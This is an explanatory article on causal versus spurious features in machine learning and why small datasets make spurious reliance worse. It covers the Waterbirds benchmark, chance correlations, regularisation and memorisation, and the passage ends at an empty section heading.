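# Learning causal features from small datasets

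## What causal and spurious features are, and what makes a dataset small

Causal feature learning is a branch of machine learning that aims to produce models that base their predictions on properties with a lasting relation to the right answer, rather than on properties that merely accompanied it in the training examples. A model here is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets these parameters using examples, each of which pairs an input, such as a photograph or a row in a table, with a label, the correct answer. A feature is any property that one can compute from the input. Some features predict the label in the training examples but fail to predict it elsewhere. This problem occurs with large datasets too, but small datasets add to it in ways that depend on what they lack.

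### Cows, camels and the ground they stand on

Suppose a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes, has to tell cows from camels in photographs. Most pictures of cows show green pasture and most pictures of camels show desert, so the classifier can get the right answer from the animal (the hump, the length of the neck) or from the ground (green or beige). The example goes back to *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which printed photographs of cows on beaches that a commercial recognition service had missed or misnamed. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) turned it into the thought experiment with camels.

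In this example, the animal's shape is the causal feature, a property of the input whose link to the label holds when circumstances change. A cow on a beach still has the shape of a cow. The colour of the ground is a spurious feature, a property that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere.

A counterexample is a training example in which the spurious feature points to the wrong label, such as a cow on sand or a camel on grass. Counterexamples matter because nothing else in the training data distinguishes the causal feature from the spurious one. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023) requires the training set to contain samples in which the spurious correlation does not hold. The best-known test case of this kind, Waterbirds, uses birds in front of land and water instead of cows and camels.

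Label and background divide the photographs into four groups: cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the group where it is least accurate. For example, a test set of 1,000 photographs might contain 475 cows on grass, 475 camels on sand and 25 photographs in each of the other two groups. A classifier that labels every animal on grass a cow and every animal on sand a camel gets the 950 photographs in the two large groups right and the other 50 wrong, so its average accuracy is 95 per cent and its worst-group accuracy is zero.

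The association between cows and grass is often due to a confounder, a variable that influences both the feature and the label and so links them without one causing the other. A plausible confounder here is the region where the photographer works, which affects both what the ground looks like and which animal appears in the photo. Changing the ground under a camel would not make it a cow.

### Two senses of "causal"

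The strict sense of "causal feature" comes from the theory of causation, where X causes Y if changing X from outside changes Y. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) applies this definition to images with an artificial example. Some images contain a horizontal bar and some a vertical bar, and a viewer may respond to an image with a certain behaviour. Seeing a horizontal bar makes the behaviour more likely. Seeing a vertical bar does not, but a hidden variable causes vertical bars to appear in images and separately makes the behaviour more likely. Both bars predict the behaviour equally well. However, adding a horizontal bar to an image by hand changes how often the behaviour follows, while adding a vertical bar does not, because the edit leaves the hidden variable unchanged.

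The distinction is between P(T | I), the probability of the behaviour T given that one observes image I, and P(T | man(I)), its probability given that somebody has manipulated the image into I. A causal feature in the strict sense is one that changes the second probability. Chalupka and colleagues also use the example of a barometer, whose needle predicts the weather very well, though pushing the needle does not change the weather. The reading may still cause a person to pack an umbrella, so the same feature can be causal for one outcome and not for another.

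Whether editing a photograph of a cow can change its label depends on where the label comes from. If the label is the animal's species, no edit changes it, because the animal determines the picture. But if the label is the word a human annotator typed after looking at the photograph, painting on a hump may well change it. Arjovsky and colleagues present this disagreement as a dialogue between two fictional students. One recalls the view that a handwritten digit is an effect of what the writer had in mind, so recognising it means reasoning from effect to cause. The other replies that most image classification predicts human annotations, which do follow from the pixels. They agree that an X-ray labelled from a biopsy of the same patient is different, because that label does not come from the image.

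Much of machine learning uses "causal" in a looser sense, to mean roughly "stable". A correlation is then spurious if we do not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. To apply this idea, Arjovsky and colleagues divide the training data into environments. An environment is a source or condition of data collection, such as one hospital, country or camera, and spurious correlations may differ between environments. For example, 80 per cent of the cows in one country's photographs might stand in green pasture, and 90 per cent in another's. This difference shows that the correlation between cows and pasture is unstable, while the shape of a cow is the same in both countries.

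Environments must differ in how their data was produced. Two random halves of one photograph collection are not two environments, because both follow the same distribution and contain about the same share of cows on grass. Researchers routinely shuffle all their examples before splitting them into training and test sets, which discards the record of what changed from source to source.

The strict and loose senses agree completely under certain conditions. Arjovsky and colleagues consider all the environments that one can produce by intervening on a single causal system, as long as the interventions create no loops, leave the average of the label given its direct causes unchanged, and keep the label's variance within bounds. A predictor is then invariant across all of these environments if and only if it uses just the direct causes of the label. But nobody has all those environments, and in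 practice the two senses differ. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives an example. The phase of the moon governs both the tides and the brightness of the night, so tide and brightness are correlated although neither affects the other. The correlation is spurious in the strict sense, but it is very stable, and a model that predicted tides from moonlight might do reasonably well.

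### "Spurious" has more than one meaning as well

Statisticians call a correlation spurious when it is not causal, whether it arose by coincidence or through a third variable. Machine-learning researchers mostly mean something else. Bell and Wang went through 287 papers on the subject and found only 12 that relied on a causal definition. The most common complaint about a correlation, in 126 papers, was that it did not generalise to new data; in 104 it was that the feature was irrelevant to the task. Another 80 objected to some harm, and 53 to the fact that a human would not use the feature. (One paper can appear under several headings.)

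Formal definitions of a spurious feature also disagree. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) discusses a proposal that a feature is spurious if it alone carries any information about the label. Its proponents had language in mind, where the meaning of a sentence should not depend on a single word, and they accept that the proposal makes all simple correlations between a feature and a label spurious. Applied to photographs, it would make both the camel's hump and the sand spurious. The causal usage, which the same paper traces back to work by Simon in 1954, would count only the sand. In *Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark for image classifiers, a non-causal feature that often occurs with a class is spurious only if the classifier treats it as part of that class. Under that definition, one has to examine the model as well as the data to tell whether grass is spurious.

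Most of these usages depend on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) illustrates this with images of waterbirds and landbirds. If the task were to classify by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird the spurious one. The images alone don't show which task the developer intended.

The stability sense is the most useful one for small datasets because one could, in principle, use further data to test whether the relation holds elsewhere. This doesn't settle what kind of further data one needs.

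### The sample and the population

Suppose a training set has ten photographs, five of cows and five of camels. Only the cows stand on grass, and all of them do. By chance, a fence post also appears in every cow photograph and in none of the camel photographs. Grass and the fence post both predict the label perfectly in these ten photographs, but for different reasons.

The fence post is a chance correlation, an association present in the sample but absent from the population it was drawn from. The population here is every photograph that the same collection method would eventually yield. If fence posts appear equally often with both animals in the long run, a few hundred more photographs will show that the match was a coincidence. Such correlations fade quickly with more data. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) calculates that the probability that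 an irrelevant yes-or-no feature perfectly matches the examples of a class halves with every example added.

Grass, unlike the fence post, is correlated with cows in the whole population. With ten thousand photographs from the same photographers, the fence post's correlation with cows would disappear, but the grass's would remain.

This holds whether the association comes from the world or from how the data were collected. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes the two. Waterbirds spend more time on water than other birds do, so the correlation between waterbirds and water exists in the world. If only the waterbird pictures bear a photographer's signature, the collection method created the correlation. The signature is not a chance correlation in the sense used here, even if it looks like one. The same method will keep producing signed waterbird pictures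 for as long as it is used.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, make nearly the same distinction based on where a model fails. A model that has learned the fence post will fail on new photographs from the same population, which they call overfitting. A model that has learned the grass will pass that test and fail only on photographs from elsewhere, and they call what it has learned a "shortcut". They add that shortcuts do not disappear when datasets grow by orders of magnitude.

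The usual safeguard, setting aside a random part of the data for testing, therefore catches only the fence post. With very little data it may miss even that, because the coincidence can easily extend to a test set of, say, four photographs.

### Three ways for a dataset to be small

People usually call a dataset small when it has few examples, but how many examples are enough depends on the number of features. A colour photograph 299 pixels on a side consists of 268,203 numbers, from which one could compute a vast number of properties. With so many candidate features, some will match the labels of ten examples by chance. The theoretical measure is sample complexity, the number of examples a method needs to reach a given error with a given probability. If a method needs 2,000 photographs to get its error below 5 per cent in 95 out of 100 attempts, its sample complexity for that error and probability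 is 2,000. The error is usually defined on the population that supplied the examples, so a low error doesn't guarantee that the method will work on a different population, such as photographs of cows on beaches.

The extreme case is few-shot learning, in which a model trains on some classes and then learns new ones from a handful of labelled examples each. For example, a classifier trained on many other animals might receive five labelled photographs of okapis and five of tapirs. These ten photographs are the support set, and the further photographs of okapis and tapirs used to test the classifier are the query set. A less extreme way to cope with few examples is to take a pretrained model, which has already been trained on a large general dataset, and adapt it to the smaller task. Beery and colleagues did this for their animal classifier, starting with a network trained on ImageNet, a large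 general collection of labelled images.

A dataset can also have many examples but few counterexamples. Suppose ten thousand photographs of cows and camels include only ten of cows on sand. The dataset is large by the usual count, but only those ten photographs, and any of camels on grass, are evidence of whether to rely on the animal or the ground when the two conflict. Collecting more photographs in the same way helps a little, since a hundred thousand would include about a hundred cows on sand, though the proportion would stay the same. If the original method never yields a cow on sand, those photographs have to be collected in a different way.

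A dataset can also be small in the number of environments it covers. Beery and colleagues use animal pictures from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion. Their training set has 13,553 images from ten locations. That is a fair number of images for learning what a coyote looks like against those ten backgrounds, but it amounts to only ten observations for learning which properties of a coyote picture persist from one place to another. Another year of pictures from the same cameras would add images but no new locations. Conversely, a set of sixty photographs, each from a different farm or desert, has few examples but many environments.

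*Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) also lists limited data, imbalance between groups and sampling noise as separate origins of spurious correlation. Calling a dataset "small" doesn't distinguish between these problems, but whether it helps to collect more of the same data, look for rare cases or collect data from a new setting depends on which problem the dataset has.

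### What ordinary training minimises

The standard way to train a model is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. It picks the parameters that minimise the average error on the training examples:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here x_i is the i-th photograph, y_i is its label, f_θ is the model with parameters θ, and ℓ measures how far the prediction is from the label. No term in the formula represents which part of a photograph led to the prediction.

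Suppose every cow in the training set stands on grass and every camel on sand. A model that classifies by the animal and one that classifies by the ground both make no training errors, so ERM does not favor the causal feature. Geirhos and colleagues likewise point out that if stars and moons always appear in particular corners of an image, the data do not determine whether a network should classify them by shape or by position.

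The problem gets worse if the causal feature is slightly less than fully informative, as when the animal in a photograph is blurred or half hidden behind a tree. The ground then carries information that the visible part of the animal does not, so a model that uses both will have a lower average error than one that uses only the animal. ERM therefore favors the model that also uses the spurious feature.

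When the formula leaves two features tied, the training procedure's bias towards simple solutions usually determines which one the model uses. For example, a large green area is simpler to detect than the outline of a cow. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, show that ordinary training can produce a model that relies on the background even when the causal feature is easy to learn and predicts the label perfectly, while the background is right only most of the time.

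ERM can still work well when the data are varied enough. If the photographs showed both animals on every sort of ground, a model that relied on the ground would make errors, and minimising those errors would push it towards relying on the animal. Arjovsky and colleagues accept this for problems in which some rule gets every label right, though they note that it would take data from a great many environments.

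A preference for simple solutions is more dangerous when there are few examples. When a model has more parameters than examples, many settings of the parameters fit the data exactly, and practitioners or the training algorithm choose among them by favouring small or simple ones. Arjovsky and colleagues construct a case with n examples and 2n input variables. Half of the variables cause the label, and the other half are effects of the label whose strength changes between environments. They choose the scales so that predicting from the causes takes coefficients on the order of a million, while predicting from the effects takes coefficients on the order of a millionth or less. A preference for small coefficients, though a sensible precaution against overfitting, then selects the spurious half.

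## Features that match the labels by chance

In the simplest case, a small dataset misleads a model because an irrelevant feature happens to match the label, such as a fence post that appears in every cow photograph. The strength of these coincidences depends mainly on the number of examples, the number of features and the noise in the labels, so we can estimate when they are likely to be a problem.

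### One useless feature

Suppose a label y depends on a causal feature c and some noise, so that y = θc + ε. The noise ε averages zero and has variance s², meaning that its average squared size is s². Now add a second feature z that is unrelated to both c and the noise, and fit the model

$$\hat{y} = \hat\theta c + \hat\beta z$$

by least squares, which picks the two weights that minimise the average squared error on n training examples. (This is ERM for a linear model.) To keep the arithmetic simple, let both features have mean zero and variance one.

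The true weight of z is zero, but the fitted weight almost never is, because in any finite sample z lines up a little with the noise. To a good approximation,

$$\hat\beta \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\,\varepsilon_i$$

Each product in the sum has mean zero and variance s², so the average of n of them has variance s²/n. The fitted weight typically differs from zero by about 0.2s with 25 examples and 0.02s with 2,500.

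The effect of the stray weight depends on how large z is when the model is in use, because the weight adds β̂²z² to the squared error of a prediction. If z keeps its variance of one, the added error averages s²/n. With 25 examples this is 0.04s², which is small next to s², the error of even a perfect model. If z becomes ten times larger, perhaps because a new instrument reports millimetres where the old one reported centimetres, z² averages 100 and the added error is about 100s²/n, or 4s² with 25 examples and 0.04s² with 2,500. With 25 examples, the total error is then about five times what it would be without z, a feature unrelated to the label. A test on data from the old instrument would have shown almost no sign of this problem.

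Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Multi-Task Generalization via Regularizing Spurious Correlation*, derive the fitted weight exactly. They study multi-task learning, in which one model learns several tasks at once, so the causal features of one task are available as useless features for the others. When the model has no more parameters than examples, their expression simplifies to

$$\hat\beta = \frac{z^\top (I-P)\,\varepsilon}{z^\top (I-P)\,z}$$

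Here z and ε stand for the lists of all n values, and multiplying by I − P removes the part of z that the causal features can reproduce. With few causal features, the denominator is close to n, so the variance is again about s²/n. Hu and colleagues show that the weight is not zero and that the model's error on new data is at least as large with the useless feature as without it, but they don't calculate how the extra error depends on the number of examples.

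They also analyse models with more parameters than examples, using the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. The weight on the useless feature then has one part that comes from the noise and another that comes from the causal signal. So the useless feature generally gets some weight even if the labels contain no noise, because spreading weight across many features keeps the sum of squares small. The s²/n rule no longer applies in this case.

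### A thousand useless features

Most datasets offer many useless features, and training tends to favour whichever ones happen to fit. For yes-or-no features like the fence post, one can simply count. A random feature of this kind agrees with all n labels with probability 2^(−n). It disagrees with all of them equally often, and a feature that is always wrong predicts as well as one that is always right. Among p random features, the expected number that separate the labels perfectly is therefore

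$$p \cdot 2^{1-n}$$

With 1,000 features and ten examples, the expected number of chance matches is about 2. With twenty examples it is about 0.002, and the number of features would have to grow a thousandfold, to a million, to bring it back to 2.

Most chance matches are only partial. The usual measure of a partial match is the correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is zero for unrelated variables in the population. In a sample of n examples, the correlation between two unrelated variables scatters around zero with a typical size of 1/√n. If one searches p unrelated features for the best match, the largest correlation (ignoring its sign) is roughly

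$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln p}{n}}$$

For 1,000 features this gives 0.53 with 50 examples and 0.053 with 5,000.

*Variance Estimation Using Refitted Cross-validation in Ultrahigh Dimensional Regression* (Fan, Guo and Hao, 2010) proves the formula for independent, normally distributed variables, provided that ln p grows more slowly than √n. *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (Fan, Shao and Zhou, 2015) gives a more precise version, in which n times the squared correlation is close to 2 ln p − ln ln p. With 1,000 features and 50 examples, this version gives a typical largest correlation of about 0.48. The simple formula's value is about a tenth too high, which is accurate enough for judging whether a dataset is at risk of chance matches.

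A selection procedure can choose an irrelevant feature over a real cause if the feature correlates by chance with the noise in the labels. Fan and colleagues (2010) give the example of a label equal to 2X₁ + 0.3X₂ plus noise of variance one. If an irrelevant ninth variable happens to have a correlation of 0.5 with the noise, the procedure may well choose it ahead of X₂, which does affect the label. The model then looks more accurate than it is, because it uses the ninth variable to fit the noise in the training examples.

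A combination of features can match the labels by chance much more closely than a single feature can. *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013) reports simulations with 60 examples and 6,400 variables, all independent of one another. The best combination of four variables was practically indistinguishable from a fifth. If the fifth were the activity of a gene that causes a disease, four irrelevant genes would seem to predict the disease about as well as that gene does.

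The same problem occurs in data from real people. Fan and colleagues (2015) used gene activity measurements from 90 people to predict the activity of one gene, CHRNA6, from 47,292 other measurements, called probes. A standard method, the lasso, selected 25 probes, and a least-squares fit on those 25 had a correlation of 0.92 with the true values, which most readers would consider excellent. They then estimated how well the best set of a given size would fit if the response were pure noise. For 23 probes, the actual fit was 0.91, while the median for noise was 0.99. Only the sets of two and three probes beat the noise benchmark, and the set of three did so narrowly, with a fit of 0.70 against a threshold of 0.69.

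The 25 probes may still be relevant, because the benchmark is harsh. It assumes a search for the best possible set, which the lasso does not carry out. The paper also reports simulations in which four of 400 variables did affect the response. With 100 examples, the lasso's fit still fell below the benchmark in 40 to 70 per cent of runs, depending on how much the variables overlapped. With 160 examples, the range was 2.5 to 19.5 per cent. A fit below the benchmark means there is too little data to tell the finding from a coincidence.

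### Where chance stops being an explanation

By the same formula, keeping every chance correlation below r takes about 2 ln p / r² examples, where p is the number of features. The number of examples needed grows only logarithmically with p. For r = 0.1, it is about 1,400 with a thousand features, 2,800 with a million and 4,100 with a billion.

Chance alone is therefore a poor explanation for failures with thousands of training examples. In a set of 500 cow and 500 camel photographs, the presence or absence of grass might predict the right label for 950. One would have to search more than 10^200 random yes-or-no features before expecting to find one that did so well by luck, so the association between grass and cows must be present in the population the photographs came from.

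Applying the formula to a neural network's training data is questionable because the network, unlike a linear model, doesn't choose from a fixed list of features. It can build new ones out of millions of pixel combinations, and a large enough network can fit even random labels. The formula can still be applied to fresh data, because the model is fixed once training ends and there is no further search. Testing the model on a few thousand new photographs from the same source can therefore separate fence posts from grass.

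A researcher can also check for chance correlations by shuffling the data. *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* does this with 148 samples from people with prostate cancer, using 12,718 genes to predict the activity of another. After the lasso chose 37 genes, the remaining prediction errors still correlated with many of the genes. Shuffling the rows of gene measurements breaks any real link between the genes and the errors, so any correlations that remain are due to chance. The correlations were stronger in the original data, so some of them were probably real, though unintended.

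### The claim that big databases are full of spurious correlations

Calude and Longo (2016), in *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that very large databases must contain arbitrary correlations, and that the number of these correlations grows with the amount of data. They are arguing against Chris Anderson, who claimed in a 2008 *Wired* essay that, with enough data, correlation makes scientific theory unnecessary.

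Their argument comes from Ramsey theory, the branch of mathematics about patterns that must appear in any large enough structure. For example, every string of nine zeros and ones contains three equal digits at equal spacing. The eight-digit string 01100110 has no such pattern, but adding a zero to the end puts zeros at positions 1, 5 and 9, and adding a one puts ones at positions 3, 6 and 9. Van der Waerden's theorem extends this result to patterns of any length and any number of different digits, provided the string is long enough. Ramsey's theorem gives a similar result for relations among the members of a set. In any group of six people, for instance, three all know each other or three are all strangers.

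These patterns appear whatever the data are about, even in data from coin tosses. Calude and Longo call a correlation spurious if it appears in a randomly generated database. They conclude that the overwhelming majority of correlations are spurious, because almost all long strings are random, meaning that no program can compress them much.

The theorems are correct and consistent with the calculation above, because they concern a different kind of correlation. A Ramsey pattern can occupy a tiny part of the data, and the analyst learns where it is only after looking. By a rough count, the longest run of equally spaced equal digits in a random string of a million digits covers about 35 positions, and the remaining digits need not follow the pattern. A predictive feature has to match the label across most of the examples, and each new example is another chance for a coincidental match to fail.

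Calude and Longo say that their analysis depends only on the number of elements in a database, so it doesn't distinguish between rows (examples) and columns (features). The distinction matters because measuring more things about the same 90 people makes chance correlations more numerous and stronger, while measuring the same things about more people makes them weaker. The warning therefore applies much better to gene studies with few patients than to a collection of millions of photographs.

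The step from "most strings are random" to "most correlations are spurious" is the weakest part of the paper. It counts all possible databases equally, but actual databases record a highly structured world. The paper's own example is evidence against this step. It reports that file compression shortens files by 13.6 per cent on average, while a random string of 2,048 digits has less than a 10^(−82) chance of shrinking that much, so a file that does is almost certainly not random. Calude and Longo are still right about Anderson, because someone who searches a huge database for any regularity, with no particular question in mind, is sure to find some that mean nothing.

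### What regularisation and cross-validation repair

Regularisation adds a penalty for large weights to the training error. The penalty applies equally to causal and useless features. In the model with one useless feature, z, a penalty equal to the sum of the two squared weights halves both weights. With 25 examples and z ten times larger in use than in training, this reduces the error due to z from 4s² to s². But halving the weight on the causal feature adds an error of about θ²/4, so the penalty increases the total error if θ is greater than about 3.5s.

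Practitioners usually set the strength of the penalty by cross-validation. They divide the examples into, say, ten parts, train on nine and test on the tenth, repeat this for each part, and keep the penalty with the lowest average error. This helps guard against fitting noise when future data will resemble the training data. It doesn't protect against a change in the scale of z, because z has its original scale in all ten parts. At that scale the useless weight adds only about 0.04s² to the error, so shrinking it barely improves the cross-validation score. Cross-validation also fails to reveal a model's reliance on the grass, as does any random test set.

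Cross-validation doesn't reliably pick out the right features either. The lasso, a popular tool for selecting features, penalises the absolute size of the weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. In a simulation in the 2015 paper by Fan and colleagues, with 160 examples and 400 variables of which four mattered, the lasso with ten-fold cross-validation selected 35 variables, including all four real ones and 31 useless ones. Fan and colleagues explain that the penalty also shrinks the real weights, so cross-validation settles on a weaker penalty, which lets in useless variables. When they stopped adding variables at the point where the fit no longer beat the noise benchmark, the lasso selected 15, including all four real ones and 11 useless ones.

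The 2010 paper by Fan and colleagues proposes splitting the data in half, selecting features on one half and fitting their weights on the other, then swapping the halves and averaging the results. A feature that matched the noise by luck in the first half is unlikely to do so again in the second. The method was designed to estimate the amount of noise in the labels, and in the paper's simulations it removed most of the error caused by chance matches. However, it works only if the first stage selects every feature that matters, using only half the examples. Going from 50 examples to 25 raises the largest chance correlation among 1,000 features from about 0.5 to about 0.7 and makes a weak cause even easier to miss.

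## The Waterbirds photographs and the shortage of counterexamples

Chance matches become rare once a training set has a few thousand examples. Waterbirds, a collection of photographs of birds against land and water backgrounds, has 4,795 training images, yet classifiers trained on them in the ordinary way still misclassify about 40 per cent of new waterbirds on land. The background, like the grass behind the cows, is correlated with the label in the whole population, and the training set has too few counterexamples, with only 240 images that break the pattern.

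### Birds pasted onto backgrounds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made Waterbirds from two existing photograph collections. They cut the birds out of one collection and pasted them onto scenes from the other. Gulls, pelicans, mallards and other seabirds and waterfowl got the label "waterbird", and all other species got the label "landbird". The water backgrounds show ocean or lakes, and the land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95 per cent of the birds of each kind have the matching background. *ExMap* (2024), a paper on making classifiers robust without group labels, lists the resulting counts:

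| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet50, a standard image network, until it classified every Waterbirds training image correctly. Its average accuracy on new images was 97.3 per cent, but only 60.0 per cent for waterbirds on land. The average weights each group by its share of the training set, so a classifier that used only the background would score 95 per cent. An average of 97.3 per cent is therefore weak evidence that the network recognises birds.

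In the test set, half the birds of each kind appear on each background, so there are enough counterexamples to measure accuracy on them. The validation set, a separate set of labelled images for choosing training settings, has the same even mix. About 600 of its roughly 1,200 images are counterexamples, more than twice as many as in the training set. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that choosing settings would be harder and noisier with a skewed validation set. Someone who had only 4,795 skewed images would have to take the validation set from those, so the published results on Waterbirds are somewhat optimistic for that person.

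### A random hundred

Suppose one draws 100 of the training images at random. On average, five of them will be counterexamples, and 1.2 will be waterbirds on land. The probability that none is a waterbird on land is

$$\frac{\binom{4739}{100}}{\binom{4795}{100}} \approx \left(1-\frac{56}{4795}\right)^{100} \approx 0.31$$

About 37 per cent of draws contain exactly one waterbird on land, and two in three contain at most one. Only about 0.6 per cent contain no counterexamples of either kind.

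If a sample has no waterbirds on land, a few landbirds on water can't make up for their absence. The rule "call it a waterbird only if it looks like one and is on water" makes no errors on such a sample, but it gets every waterbird on land wrong.

A random sample of 100 images still has about 5 per cent counterexamples, but their number falls from 240 to about five. A model trained on the sample may rely more on the background, depending on how much the number of counterexamples matters when their share stays the same.

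### Learning the background and memorising the exceptions

The ResNet50 classified all 56 training images of waterbirds on land correctly but got 40 per cent of new ones wrong. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, attribute this gap to memorisation. A model memorises an image when it learns its label from details peculiar to that image, which don't help it classify other images.

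They trained models of different sizes with reweighting, which weights the error on each example so that all four groups count equally. For Waterbirds, they passed each image through a fixed pretrained network and computed between 1 and 10,000 random combinations of the resulting features. They then fitted a logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities, to these combinations. The model with 90 combinations did best, misclassifying 17.7 per cent of its worst training group and 26.6 per cent of its worst test group. Models large enough to fit every training image had a lower average error but misclassified at least 42.4 per cent of their worst test group.

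The pattern was the same on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which blond hair is correlated with being female. As the network grew, the error on the worst group rose from 25.6 per cent to more than 60 per cent.

The proposed mechanism is that training tends towards the solution that requires less memorisation. A large enough model can fit all 4,795 training images by classifying by the background and memorising the 240 exceptions. It can also fit them by classifying by the bird and memorising the images in which the bird alone gives the wrong answer, perhaps because it is small or in an odd pose. If that happens in one image in ten, the second solution requires memorising about 480 images, so training would tend towards using the background.

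To make this precise, Sagawa and colleagues analyse a linear model in which each input consists of one number for the bird, one for the background and a long list of random numbers peculiar to the image. Putting weight on one image's random numbers corrects the prediction for that image and barely affects the others, because long random lists are nearly perpendicular to one another. Each memorised image thus adds a roughly fixed amount to the sum of squared weights. Let w_back be a suitable set of weights that fits every training image without using the bird, and let w_bird be any set that does so without using the background. Then

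$$\|w_{\text{back}}\|^2 \le c_1 + c_2\,\frac{n_{\text{min}}}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \|w_{\text{bird}}\|^2 \ge c_3\,\frac{n}{\sigma^2}$$

where n_min is the number of counterexamples, n is the number of training examples, σ² measures the size of the random numbers, and c₁, c₂ and c₃ are constants. When logistic regression can fit every example, training it without a penalty leads to the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, up to scale. If counterexamples are rare enough, that solution relies on the background. Reweighting doesn't change this, because the end point of training is the same with or without the extra weight on rare groups.

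The full proof requires at least 2,000 ordinary examples for every counterexample, while Waterbirds has 19. The simulations in the same paper are closer to Waterbirds, with 3,000 examples and nine ordinary ones for every counterexample. In these simulations, the best small model got 28.5 per cent of its worst group wrong, and the largest models got about 55 per cent wrong. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced the spurious feature with noise, or made half of the examples counterexamples, large models did best on the worst group too.

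The 2019 experiments also support the idea that the network learns the background first. After one pass through the training images, the ResNet50 classified 86.2 per cent of them correctly, but only 7.1 per cent of the group it did worst on. After 300 passes it classified all of them correctly. The longer training must also have taught it something about birds, because a network relying only on the background and memorisation would have got nearly all new waterbirds on land wrong, and this one got 60 per cent right.

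The memorisation argument alone doesn't imply that small datasets are worse. If the share of counterexamples stays constant, the number of images to memorise falls by the same factor under both solutions. With 100 images, the numbers are five and ten instead of 240 and 480.

But the argument assumes that the bird and the background are equally easy to learn, which is unlikely with 100 images. A model can probably learn the difference between forest and sea from that many, but not the difference between a gull and a crow in every pose. If it classified by the bird, it would then have to memorise a larger share of the images. Shrinking the dataset also makes any given model larger relative to the data. The classifier with 90 features could not fit all 4,795 images, but 90 features are usually enough to fit almost any labelling of 100 images. When a model can fit every training image, reweighting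 has no effect on the final solution.

### What later work confirmed and corrected

The finding that larger models do worse on rare groups applies to reweighted training. Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found that ordinary training on Waterbirds gave a worst-group error of about 44 per cent whatever the size of the model. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) notes the same restriction and analyses ordinary training. It proves a trade-off between reliance on the spurious feature and error on data from the training distribution, so some reliance can reduce that error.

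Even with balanced training, larger models aren't always worse. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* trained networks of different sizes on artificial data, using separate batches for the counterexamples. Larger networks were more robust when the causal feature could predict every label, but only through a complicated rule. They were more prone to use the spurious feature when the causal feature could not predict every label, especially if counterexamples were scarce. This fits the memorisation account, in which the background has an advantage only if classifying by the bird leaves errors to memorise.

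Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, ask when a network that has learned a spurious feature will abandon it during training. They consider weight decay, a form of regularisation that shrinks all the weights a little at every step. If the solution based on the spurious feature needs larger weights than the one based on the causal feature, the shrinkage should eventually push the network from one to the other. They derive a delay proportional to

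$$\frac{1}{\eta\lambda}\,\log\frac{V_{\text{spurious}}}{V_{\text{causal}}}$$

where η is the size of the training steps, λ is the strength of the weight decay, and each V is the sum of squared weights of a solution.

They tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images. They added coloured borders that matched the class in a chosen share of the training images, then measured accuracy on photographs without borders. Accuracy was 78.2 per cent when half of the borders matched, 74.8 per cent when 80 per cent did, and 58.5 per cent when 95 per cent did, which left about 2,500 counterexamples. When every border matched, leaving no counterexamples, accuracy was 10.2 per cent, about the same as guessing.

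The theory itself is less well supported. The delay didn't vary with the weight decay as predicted. On Waterbirds, a small network's worst-group accuracy stayed between about 7 and 9 per cent at every strength of weight decay. The theory also assumes that the spurious solution has the larger weights, whereas in the analysis by Sagawa and colleagues it has the smaller ones. The preprint is also inconsistent on this point, since one of its supporting arguments assumes that the spurious solution has the smaller weights.

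### How few examples can plant a pattern

Waterbirds has more than a thousand photographs of waterbirds on water, so a network has many examples from which to learn the background. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, studied how few examples a network needs to learn a spurious correlation. They added a pattern, such as a small square in a corner or faint noise over the whole picture, to a few training images of one class. After training, they added the same pattern to test images and counted how often the predicted probability of that class rose by more than 0.1.

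Adding the strongest noise pattern to one to three of the 50,000 or 60,000 training images had a marked effect. Small, localised patterns generally had weaker effects. Accuracy on unaltered test images barely changed, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem. Accuracy on test images with the pattern began to fall further once 10 to 100 training images contained it.

Yang and colleagues also tried natural backgrounds, using about 56,000 photographs that show sixty kinds of object in six contexts, such as autumn, grass and water. They removed every training photograph with one context, then put back a few showing a single kind of object, so that, for example, only aeroplanes appeared in autumn scenes. They then counted how often the network mistook other objects in autumn scenes for aeroplanes. Ten such photographs had a statistically significant effect in five of nine trials.

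These experiments contain no counterexamples, because every training image with the pattern belongs to the same class. The noise is also identical in every altered image, which makes it easier to learn than a forest that looks different each time. So the experiments don't show that a network would learn a rare pattern if some training images contradicted it. But small datasets often contain features without counterexamples. If three of 100 training photographs have the same watermark and all three show waterbirds, none of the photographs contradicts the rule that the watermark means a waterbird.

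Weight decay and random input noise both weakened the planted correlations with little loss of accuracy, but neither removed them completely. Yang and colleagues also tried two methods for deleting the influence of particular examples after training, and neither worked well.

### Shrinking Waterbirds

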